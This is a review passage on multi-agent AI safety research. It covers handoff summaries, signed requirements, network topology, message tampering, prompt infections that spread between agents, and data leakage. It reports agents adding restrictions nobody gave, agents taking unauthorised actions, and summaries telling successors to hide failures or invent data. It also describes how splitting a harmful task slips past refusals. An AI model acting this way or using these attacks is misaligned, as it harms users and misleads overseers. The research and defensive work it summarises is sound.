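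Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of compressing information once from that of compressing it repeatedly. In each chain, eight agents took turns playing one round in a small world with hidden rules, and each left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. Compared with a single agent that remembered all eight rounds, the chains lost 19% to 48% of what the models gained from experience.

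Swapping agents caused none of this loss. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Longer notes helped too, but asking writers to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open changed little.

Liu measured learning, not safety, and the agents had to work out the rules themselves. Writing each summary from the original record should also help when the rules are stated, because the model can pick up a rule that an earlier summary missed, which it couldn't do from that summary alone.

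### Permissions and rules that nobody gave

Summaries can also add policy. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when their context windows fill up. The software then deletes most of the history, and the agent continues from its summary. Every task had a ledger of permissions, so Chu could check each summary against what the agent was allowed to do.

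On new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained an unfounded restriction, such as a need for approval before publishing a page that the agent was free to publish. Unfounded permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These rates are probably too low. Two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, and when Chu reread 60 items from an earlier set, Chu counted 18 cases, while the AI readers had confirmed 7.

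When a summary omits a fact, an action can appear to be permitted when it is not. Of 42 unfounded permissions on held-out tasks, 18 followed an approval that somebody had withdrawn. For example, one summary recorded that a manager had approved a name change but not that he had withdrawn the approval two steps later. Another 21 followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything.

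Chu measured the effect by restarting agents from the same point with the false permission replaced by neutral text. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. The effect of removing unfounded restrictions was less certain. The planned test found no significant change in how often agents asked for approval, and a follow-up found a small change that depended on a few tasks.

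Removing a false permission from a summary prevents more unauthorised actions than contradicting it. Chu planted a false approval in otherwise sound summaries, and agents took the unauthorised action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions below the summary reduced the number only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence with neutral text reduced it to 1. A separate list of rules may therefore fail to protect an agent that also reads a summary contradicting it.

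Many of the invented restrictions seem to come from vague instructions. The original prompt told agents that "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with unfounded restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new wording works only if the rules or the request name every required approval.

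Chu mainly tested handoffs from an agent to its own successor, using small models. But Chu reports that OpenAI has seen the same problem in its training runs, where it flagged summaries in which a model told the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. Such summaries were 2.15% of one model's total and 0.27% of another's.

### Separate fields and typed formats

One remedy is to give rules their own place in the handoff, so that they don't compete with facts for space. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that a separate channel restored constraints that summaries had dropped, according to Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*. The scores for rules that Wang and colleagues measured without a hard word cap give weaker support:

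| Handoff format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Free text, with an instruction to keep rules | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| JSON with a field for rules | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The template helped DeepSeek a lot and the other two models hardly at all. JSON did worse than free text with two of the three models, and GPT-5-mini's JSON handoffs used more than eight times as many tokens as the transcripts. Even with a field for rules, the writer has to recognise each rule and record it accurately.

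Sun and colleagues had better results with a format that kept the blocker's fields during compression. This format weakened 27.8% of blockers, compared with 97.2% for compression over several stages, and led to no forbidden actions. Fields for the specific requirements an agent must follow may work better than a general field for rules, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

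The content of the fields matters more than their format. Wang and colleagues also tried an allowlist, which lists the audiences allowed to see each fact. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek and 4 of 48 with Qwen3. But the researchers filled in the lists from the correct answers. When they made 5% of the labels wrong, 2 or 3 replies leaked, and at 30%, 11 to 15 did. When they reversed the permissions but kept the same format, 35 to 44 leaked.

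Deleting forbidden phrases from the handoff removed every exact match, but two outside readers agreed that 10 of 130 replies still revealed the private information in other words. A reply that mentions "a legal matter" can reveal much of what the deleted phrase did.

### Signed requirements

Chen and colleagues went further and had software check the final decision against the original requirements. In their tests, a coordinator reads a request and divides it between two workers, and another agent merges their results. In one request, anyone who gets administrator access must also have a security review, and the vendor's remote connection must be off if there is a review. Each worker controls only some of these settings, so neither can ensure that the final decision obeys both rules.

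The coordinator copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a condition that software can test, such as "if security review is 1, vendor connection must be 0". The software discards any requirement whose quotation isn't in the request, then signs the list. Before accepting a decision, it checks the signature and tests the decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merging agent gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision also fails, the system takes no action. Signing whole messages would not test the agents' final decision.

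The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke an original requirement. In the tampering test, an attacker rewrote a requirement as it passed between agents. In the injection test, the attacker added one line to the request before the coordinator made its list.

| Model and condition | Free text | JSON | Unsigned list | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 62.5% | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
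| Qwen3-8B, tampering | 91.7% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, injection | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no attack | not tested | 2.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, tampering | not tested | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, injection | not tested | 72.2% | 80.6% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b, no attack | not tested | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| gemma-4-12b, tampering | not tested | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
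| gemma-4-12b, injection | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% |

Without an attack, the signed lists helped only Qwen3-8B, by blocking bad decisions. They did not change how often the system with that model reached a correct decision, which was 43.8% of runs with either JSON or signed lists. The other two models already did well with JSON, and their results were slightly worse with the lists because of errors in copying the requirements.

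The zeros under tampering follow from the design. An altered list no longer matches its signature, so the system refuses to act. An attacker who can alter messages can therefore still stop the work. Unsigned lists gave much less protection because the software enforced the attacker's version.

The injection results are more worrying. Every harmful decision that passed the signed system came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Chen and colleagues later tested extra checks before signing, including one for requirements missing from the list. These checks blocked all the harmful decisions caused by the injections, but also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Some of the words the checks looked for came from the attacks used in the test, so an injection worded differently might get past them.

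Checking conditions in software still works better than asking another model to check them. On the same Qwen3-8B runs with signed lists, under two other attacks, the software caught 78.7% of decisions that broke a requirement, while the model caught 59.0% and raised more false alarms.

### Room for rules and room for attacks

Longer messages might reduce these losses, but they also give an attacker more room. A field with a few permitted values can't hold an instruction in prose, as the earlier bit count showed. If a developer lets the payer open the supplier's email, the payer gets another chance to find a missing warning but is also exposed to anything an attacker wrote there.

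A blocker can fit in a very short message. Suppose a handoff has one field for stop or go, one for 16 possible conditions, one for 32 people who can resolve them and one for 4 fallbacks. These fields allow 2 × 16 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 combinations, which is 12 bits. They could express an instruction to hold the invoice until Priya confirms the bank details by phone, but they couldn't carry a new instruction from the supplier's email. They would also need a value for "another problem, stop and ask a person", because the developer can't foresee every condition.

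A false value can still fit a narrow format, as in the earlier spending example. Chen and colleagues used lists that allowed only simple conditions on named settings, and forged conditions still got through when the lists were unsigned. The lists also contained quotations in ordinary language, so the experiment doesn't show how well a strictly narrow channel would resist injection.

Chen and colleagues shortened handoffs to 120 words only in runs without an attacker, so their results don't show how message length affects safety under attack. In those runs, harmful decisions with Qwen3-8B rose from 62.5% to 75.0% for free text but stayed at 56.2% for JSON and 14.6% for signed lists. Under attack, shortening might remove an injected instruction, or it might keep the instruction and remove the rule against it. The second outcome is a concern because an attacker can word an instruction as an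 ordinary fact, and ordinary facts survived compression best.

For the payer, a short handoff with reserved fields seems safer than a long one, as long as the order to stop doesn't depend on the summary. The payment software could itself compare the supplier's bank details with those used for the last payment and hold the transfer if they differ. Priya's confirmation would then release the payment, regardless of the checker's note.

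## Experiments on who can talk to whom

A rule about payments only helps if it reaches the agent that pays, and the topology determines how many other agents the rule must pass through first. Researchers have compared star, chain and mesh topologies against three threats: harmful user requests, agents that spread false information, and leaks of private data. The safest topology depends on the threat, and results for the same threat sometimes conflict.

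### Harmful requests

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious user who can write requests but can't change the agents or their software. They took harmful tasks from existing tests of single agents: 100 web browser tasks (such as phishing and fraud), 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 computer desktop tasks. They kept the tasks and scoring fixed and compared 13 configurations, which differed in how agents divided the work, who could write to whom, and what each agent could see. None of the prompts contained safety instructions, so any refusals came from the models' training.

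The experiments comparing topologies divided the work among four specialists. In the browser, for example, one specialist could only click, another could only fill in text, a third could only scroll and the fourth could only open pages. The star topology also had a coordinator. The table shows how many harmful tasks GPT-4o, an older model, completed.

| Environment | Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
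|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 100 | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Code | 160 | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 44 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The largest differences, such as 15 code tasks for the single agent and 68 for the chain, are too big to be due to chance. The mesh's advantage over the single agent in the browser is only 7 tasks against 10.

The desktop results are much less certain. The rates of 4.5% and 15.9% correspond to two and seven of 44 tasks. If the two configurations were equally risky, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. The single agent and the chain each took at least one harmful action in ten of the tasks, but the chain finished more of its ten.

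The same topology can be safe or risky depending on how the agents divide the work. In the browser tasks, a star with one agent carrying out the coordinator's plan completed 3% to 5% of harmful tasks, fewer than an agent working alone. With two specialists, the star completed 38%. In the code tasks, even a star with one agent carrying out the plan raised the rate, to between 14.4% and 25.0%.

In the browser, the stars with specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the danger.

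### Why splitting a task can hide the harm

In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonated a supplier to obtain confidential project details. The single agent refused. In the star, the coordinator told its specialists to fill in the address, the subject and the text, and then to click "send". No agent refused, and the email went out. Each specialist started every step with a fresh context that contained the coordinator's latest instruction but not the user's request.

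Hagag and colleagues conclude that an agent can't recognise that the overall task is harmful if it sees only its own step. An agent in the mesh can see the user's goal and refuse on its own. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) suggests the same explanation for a computer-use agent that always refused when it worked alone but almost never did inside a multi-agent system.

This explanation fits only some of the evidence. Hagag and colleagues recorded when agents refused, and whether a system that didn't refuse took harmful actions without finishing the task.

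| Environment and configuration | Refused during planning | Refused after delegation | Harmful action, task unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, single agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Browser, star | 45.0% | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Browser, chain | 53.0% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 78.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Code, single agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Code, star | 25.6% | 31.9% | 25.0% |
| Code, chain | 8.1% | 26.2% | 23.1% |
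| Code, mesh | 33.1% | 26.9% | 19.4% |

As the explanation predicts, the specialists in the browser star rarely refused. But planning refusals also fell, from 75% to 45%, and a limited view can't explain that because the coordinator read the whole request. Having a coordinator doesn't explain the drop either, because planning refusals were between 82% and 94% when the coordinator had only one executor. Hagag and colleagues suggest that coordinators divide a task without assessing whether it is safe. If so, the coordinator doesn't check for harm even though it has the whole request, and the specialists have too little information to detect it.

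In the code tasks, agents often refused after delegation, even in the star. Part of a malicious program may look suspicious by itself, while a mouse click rarely does. The chain had the fewest planning refusals, possibly because its sequence of design, coding, review and testing resembles ordinary engineering work. Hagag and colleagues think this resemblance made harmful requests look like legitimate specifications to the later agents.

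### Private and shared memory

Hagag and colleagues tested whether showing agents more of the work makes them safer, as it should if a narrow view is the only problem. They let GPT-4o agents see either their own earlier reasoning or a shared history of every agent's actions, observations and reasoning. The table shows the share of harmful tasks the agents completed.

| Environment and topology | Private memory | Own reasoning visible | Shared memory |
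|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| Browser, mesh | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Code, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Code, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

Only one of the six combinations, the mesh in the code tasks, improved consistently, with completed tasks falling from 33 to 24. Three showed no clear trend, and two got worse, including the desktop mesh, where each step added one completed task.

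Shared memory can help agents both notice a harmful pattern and coordinate the harmful work. It improved coordination in the browser mesh, where success on harmless tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.6%.

In the browser star, the specialists saw far more, yet the system completed just as many harmful tasks, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. But a history of clicks and instructions isn't the same as the user's request. A more direct test would give each specialist the original request and change nothing else, which none of the 13 configurations did.

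### What stronger models changed

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five other models. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful tasks each one completed.

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 |

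GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every browser configuration, including those outside this table. In the code tasks, it completed at most 2 of 160 in any configuration. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which may let a model recognise harm from partial information. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

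Counting only completed tasks also understates how much the configuration affected GPT-5.4. When a coordinator gave one executor a detailed plan, the system took at least one harmful action in 28 of the 100 browser tasks, compared with 3 for the single agent. It completed only 3 of those 28 tasks, but harmful actions can do damage even if the task is never finished. On the 44 desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 5 as a single agent and 7 with a coordinator and one executor.

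### False information inside the network

An earlier experiment, from 2024, ranked the topologies differently. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which was an attacker. Each agent first answered alone, then read its neighbours' answers and answered again, for ten rounds in total. The attacker defended a wrong answer throughout. The table shows the accuracy of the five honest agents in the last round. In the first round, their accuracy was about 94% on factual statements, 64% on commonsense questions and 87% on mathematics in every topology.

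| Topology | Factual statements | Commonsense questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Cycle | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Star | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| All to all | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that densely connected networks are easier to corrupt. The star network's results on facts and commonsense support this, but the densest network, in which every agent could write to every other, performed second best on facts and best on mathematics.

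The attacker's position explains part of the pattern. According to the paper's centrality values, the attacker was at the hub of the star but at the end of the chain, so it could write to every honest agent in the star and to only one in the chain. Moving it to the middle of the chain or the edge of the star might have changed the ranking.

The star network in *NetSafe* also linked the outer agents in a ring, whereas the specialists in the star that Hagag and colleagues tested could not write to each other. The two results for a "star" therefore concern different networks.

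The effect also depended on what the attacker said. When it defended stereotypes instead of false facts, the honest agents' accuracy stayed at or near 100% in every topology. In the all-to-all network, their arguments raised the attacker's accuracy from 4.7% to 22.8%, while in the tree the attacker's accuracy never exceeded 10.9%. Additional links can therefore spread corrections as well as errors.

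### Whether the kind of attacker explains the difference

The two studies might disagree because their attackers differ. When a user sends a harmful request, each agent that can see it has a chance to refuse, so showing it to more agents should make the system safer. When one agent spreads false information, each additional link exposes another agent to it, so adding links should increase the harm. If this were the whole explanation, dense networks would do worse than sparse ones whenever the bad content came from inside the network.

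A more recent experiment, *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Five agents predicted people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a prediction based only on the person's sex, accompanied by an openly sexist justification. They counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

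With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first answer in a chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions, and replacing the second changed 32%. In the all-to-all network and a slightly sparser mesh, replacing up to three of the five agents' answers changed few decisions. Replacing four changed only 12% of later decisions in the all-to-all network and 10% in the mesh. Qwen3-8B moved toward the bias, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B in a chain often moved away from it.

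The source of the bad content therefore can't explain the disagreement by itself. Three other differences between *NetSafe* and *Corrupting Ties* probably matter:

- The *NetSafe* attacker argued in every round, while Chataigner and colleagues replaced answers in only one round.
- The chain in *NetSafe* let agents answer alone and then revise repeatedly. In *Corrupting Ties*, each agent after the first answered once, after reading its predecessor's answer.
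- *Corrupting Ties* used a majority vote to reach the final decision in its dense networks. This absorbed some changes in individual answers, although fewer individual answers had changed there to begin with.

The share of an agent's reading that comes from the corrupted source may also matter. In the *Corrupting Ties* chain, the agent after the replaced answer read no other agent's answer. In the all-to-all network, an agent that read the replaced answer also read three others. In *NetSafe*, the all-to-all network did better than the star. Each honest agent read the attacker's answer alongside four honest ones in the all-to-all network, but only two in the star.

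The share of honest agents that read the attacker's answers directly doesn't fully explain the results. In *NetSafe*, the tree did worse than the all-to-all network on facts, although only two of its honest agents read those answers directly. False claims can also spread through honest agents that come to believe them.

Extra honest messages help only if the honest agents know enough to correct the error. In *Corrupting Ties*, every agent had the full facts about each person. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested an all-to-all network of GPT-4.1 agents in which the honest agents each had only part of the truthful evidence from a news article. One malicious agent added misinformation, which appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. After three rounds, 19.3% of the critical facts remained, compared with 46.5% without the attacker. The all-to-all network in *NetSafe* may have done best on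 mathematics because agents can check a calculation by redoing it, which they can't do with a fact they don't know.

Other results make a universal ranking of network structures unlikely. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found significant harm from misinformation in chains, all-to-all networks and networks whose agents chose their own connections. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while keeping useful information. This fits the trade-off that *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes, in which dense networks spread errors quickly and sparse ones make it harder for agents to correct each other.

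The results agree more closely about hubs. In the *Corrupting Ties* star network, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions with Qwen3-8B. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) similarly suggests that a coordinator can limit the influence of malicious agents around it, unless the attacker controls the coordinator. The coordinator in the invoice system is therefore a good place for strict checks, but only if a check on the payment itself doesn't depend on the coordinator.

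None of these studies separated the effect of the attacker from that of the network. To do that, researchers would have to test the same teams and tasks against both a malicious user and a malicious agent, placing the agent in each position in turn.

### Leaks of private data

Extra connections between agents are a clearer danger to privacy than to accuracy, because an honest majority can outvote a false answer but can't undo a leak once an attacker has read the secret.

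*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of four to six agents. One agent had a document with invented personal details in its memory, another, the attacker, tried to obtain them, and the rest cooperated normally. The agents worked on a related question for up to ten rounds. The researchers measured the share of the private details that appeared in the attacker's final message or that a judge model could reliably infer from it.

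Leakage rose with the number of connections and the target's centrality, and fell with the distance between attacker and target. The all-to-all network and a star with an outer ring leaked the most, and chains and trees leaked the least. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds. The amount of leakage varied by model, but the broad pattern stayed the same. Places and times leaked more readily than identity credentials.

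In early tests, agents often refused when told openly to steal personal data, so the main experiments presented the questions as necessary for the task. A filter that looks only for openly malicious requests could miss these questions.

Data can also reach the wrong agent without an attacker. For example, the checker might be allowed to tell the coordinator that a supplier is short of cash. When the coordinator asks a scheduling agent to move the payment date, it might include this detail as the reason, even though the scheduling agent is not authorized to receive it.

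*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured data leakage in 485 scenarios with two to ten agents. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across topologies. But disclosure to the agents added in larger topologies ranged from 0% to 52.2%, where the 0% is true by definition because the two-agent system had no added agents. The result still shows that a measure of whether data leaked can stay flat while more agents see the data.

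Leakage depended on the software framework as well as the topology. When Ogundoyin and Ikram kept the topology fixed and changed the framework, leakage varied 150-fold. Two systems with the same topology can therefore have very different privacy risks.

According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, *AgentLeak* (2026) found that shared memory and messages between agents leaked protected details at 2.1 times the rate of final outputs. An audit of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of the violations.

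### What messages reveal about the topology

The topology can be worth hiding, because an attacker who knows it can target the hub instead of an outer agent. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an attacker could reconstruct the topology from an ordered log of the agents' messages. The attacker didn't know the agents' roles or connections, but related content in different messages can show which agents had read each other's work.

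The best method scored over 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that falls when an attacker misses real links or invents false ones. This was a best case for the attacker, and the agents used small models. Cheung and colleagues then added decoy messages along links the system didn't need, which lowered the score to 0.62 while largely preserving the system's ordinary performance. *WebWeaver* (2026) studies an attacker with less access, who infers the topology from a single agent's context. Keeping the network diagram secret therefore offers limited protection if an attacker can read the messages.

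A reconstructed diagram doesn't necessarily show which agents matter most. *MESA* (2026) points out that the links show which messages are possible, but the task determines which ones influence the result.

Developers can use the same kind of log to find faults. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared failures in 851 logs from multi-agent systems. Systems that passed work forward in stages tended to withhold information or ignore what earlier agents had said. Systems with a central coordinator had more trouble checking their results, and systems with a shared message pool more often drifted from the original instructions. These topologies came from different frameworks, which could have caused some of the differences, but the patterns were broadly similar in 408 logs from a single framework. Telling a small model the topology and its usual failures raised its score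 at identifying what had gone wrong from 0.173 to 0.350, close to the 0.372 that GPT-5.4 achieved from the log alone.

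## Tests of tampered and spreading messages

An attacker who can read the agents' messages may also be able to change them. In the "Agent-in-the-Middle" experiments by He and colleagues, the attacker controlled only the messages that reached one agent, not the agents themselves.

### Altering the messages to one agent

He et al. built teams of three to six GPT-4o agents using the AutoGen and Camel frameworks. The teams answered multiple-choice science questions or wrote short programs. The attacker wanted the team either to refuse the task or to produce a specific bad output. For the questions, this output was a wrong answer letter, and for the programs, it was an extra function that scans the user's files. The table shows attack success rates with AutoGen.

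| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | All to all | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Wrong answer, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Extra function, basic programs | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, basic programs | 85.9% | 74.1% | 87.8% | 65.8% |

The attack succeeded at least 40.7% of the time across both frameworks and all tasks. The chain was usually the most vulnerable structure because its last agent saw only what the victim had written. In the other structures, honest agents could discuss a wrong answer and object to it. Agents probably objected less to an extra function because the program still worked.

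The attacker moved each answer letter four places along the alphabet, for example from B to F. The questions only had options A to D, so a simple format check would have rejected every altered answer.

The victim's position also affected how often attacks succeeded. In the tree, child agents report to parents, which settle the answer. With AutoGen, attacking a parent instead of a child raised the success rate for wrong biology answers from 40.7% to 67.4%. The paper describes this increase as about 15%, but its figures show 26.7 percentage points. With Camel, the rate rose 28.3 points, from 68.2% to 96.5%. However, the paper's main results list only 48.7% for the same child, which would make the rise larger.

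In the all-to-all teams, the attack's success rate was 43.9% when the victim spoke second and 95.3% when it spoke last, probably because fewer agents could object before a judge model read the discussion. He and colleagues didn't attack the first speaker, so this result can't be compared directly with the first speaker's advantage in debates. *MESA* compares positions more systematically. It replaces the messages on one link at a time with false but relevant information, keeps the attacker's goal the same, and lets all later agents run normally.

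He and colleagues also attacked two software-writing systems. In MetaGPT, a chain of agents, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or chief product officer agents, but succeeded 45.4% to 69.3% of the time through the chief technology officer and programmer agents. ChatDev sets a goal and a required output for each phase, which leaves little room for code in the phases before programming.

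Few attackers would have this kind of access, because many frameworks pass messages inside a single program, and encryption protects messages that travel over a network. *MIRROR* (2026) focuses on a threat that encryption between machines does not prevent, an untrusted intermediary that handles the message on the way. Signatures verified by the receiving agent would address this, but each agent would then need a private key, and agents are prone to leaking what is in their context.

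### Smaller changes over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle is effective but fairly easy to notice. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a less conspicuous attacker, who controls some of the links and makes small changes over several rounds. Each altered message had to stay close in meaning to the original, and the attacker could skip a round to avoid detection. The victims ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, which also checked every message.

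This attack succeeded 71.8% to 95.3% of the time, depending on the task and topology. In the same tests, the version of Agent-in-the-Middle designed to produce a specific output succeeded 47.6% to 81.8% of the time. The new attack was also better at getting past the checker, with stealth scores of 67.5 to 82.6 out of 100, compared with 29.6 to 48.5 for Agent-in-the-Middle.

Yan and colleagues argue that an attacker does better to spread a change over several rounds, because a single small change usually has little effect and a single large one is easy to detect. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the same attacker over one round and over several. Agent-in-the-Middle also adapts over repeated exchanges, so their comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

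Other differences could explain much of the gain. The new attacker succeeded 74.6% to 90.2% of the time with its special training, but only 31.9% to 36.3% without it. It also chose its own goal for each task, so it may have picked easier goals.

### Messages that agents pass on

Both of these attackers need continuing access to a channel. An attacker can avoid this by planting a message that agents pass on to one another. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history, because one agent that failed to pass the message on could then stop it. In simulated towns where GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, the message reached every agent in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. This happened only when the attack also influenced how the agents'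 memory ranked the message. Otherwise, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero.

In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how such a message could reach a well-protected agent, one that can run commands and change files but takes input only from other agents. The attacker can't see or change messages between agents. The attacker can only plant content in web pages or files that an outward-facing agent reads, send the system ordinary requests, and read its final answers.

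The attacker first inferred the topology from the system's answers (average accuracy score 0.94 out of 1), then used it to plan a route to the target. The table shows how often the target took a harmful action, averaged over three frameworks. The last column shows the result when the attacker didn't know the topology and sent the content to every agent it could reach.

| Topology | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o, topology unknown |
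|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 52.0% | 70.7% | 61.3% | 6.7% |
| Tree | 48.0% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 5.3% |
| Ring | 44.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 4.7% |
| Mesh | 46.0% | 53.3% | 44.7% | 2.7% |
| Chain | 41.0% | 58.7% | 47.3% | 3.3% |

Attack success rates ranged from 40% to 78%, counting tests where the attacker wanted a harmless but irrelevant action. All three models the study tested are now old.

The chain did relatively well in Liang and colleagues' tests but was usually the most vulnerable topology in the Agent-in-the-Middle tests, probably because the number of agents that had to relay the content differed. In the Agent-in-the-Middle tests, He and colleagues altered the messages to the second of three agents, so only one more agent had to accept the result. In Liang and colleagues' tests, several agents in a row had to pass the content on. If each agent does so with a probability of 0.8, for example,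 the content survives five relays only 33% of the time.

The attack also worked on two widely used applications, one for research and one for financial trading. It succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios, with up to ten attempts at each. In two of the three failures, the system saved the planted content to a file that no agent read again. In the third, the input was mostly numbers, which left little room for text. That failure is only one case, but it supports the earlier argument that a narrow channel can keep instructions out.

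### When spread grows and when it stops

Whether a message spreads widely depends on how many more agents each affected agent reaches. Call an agent infected if it has accepted the attacker's content and passes it on. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. If an infected agent reaches k clean agents, and each accepts the content and passes it on with probability p, then:

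R = k × p

Suppose a company has many purchasing agents, each of which writes to four others, and 40% of the receivers accept the content and pass it on. Each infected agent then infects an average of R = 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 others. Those infect 2.56 more on average, and the number keeps growing. The company can stop this growth by halving either the number of agents each one writes to or the acceptance rate, which lowers R to 0.8.

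| Change | Agents reached | Acceptance rate | R | New infections in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Fewer links | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lower acceptance | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 |

When R is below 1, the expected total number of infected agents, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), or five agents when R = 0.8. The outbreak ends, but the payer could still be infected before it does. In a chain, R can't exceed 1 because each agent writes to only one other, but the content can still reach the last agent.

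*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the calculation down further, multiplying the contact rate by the time an agent stays infected and by the probabilities that the content arrives, works and persists. Finding and cleaning infected agents sooner therefore lowers R even if the links and acceptance rate stay the same. The threshold of 1 assumes that infected agents act independently and that plenty of clean agents remain. Neither assumption holds well in a small team of agents that share a model.

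Estimates of R can vary widely with the assumptions. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses success rates from its attack tests to project an R of 21 to 32 for a modeled network in which each agent contacts five others per cycle and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, the same formula would give an R of about 1.6 to 2.4.

### Spread among newer models

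*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R in simulations with models from 2025 and 2026. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't write to each other, but people shared files that their assistants had read or written. The attacker planted content in one file and ran an outside service that infected assistants sent their new files to.

The main tests used 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants, all running the same model. An assistant counted as having adopted the attacker's goal if the goal appeared in its memory.

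| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row | Chance of adopting it after reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

In larger simulations that started with 30 assistants and three infected files, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average then fell below 1 as the number of clean assistants shrank. By the end, the attack had reached 60% to 80% of the assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

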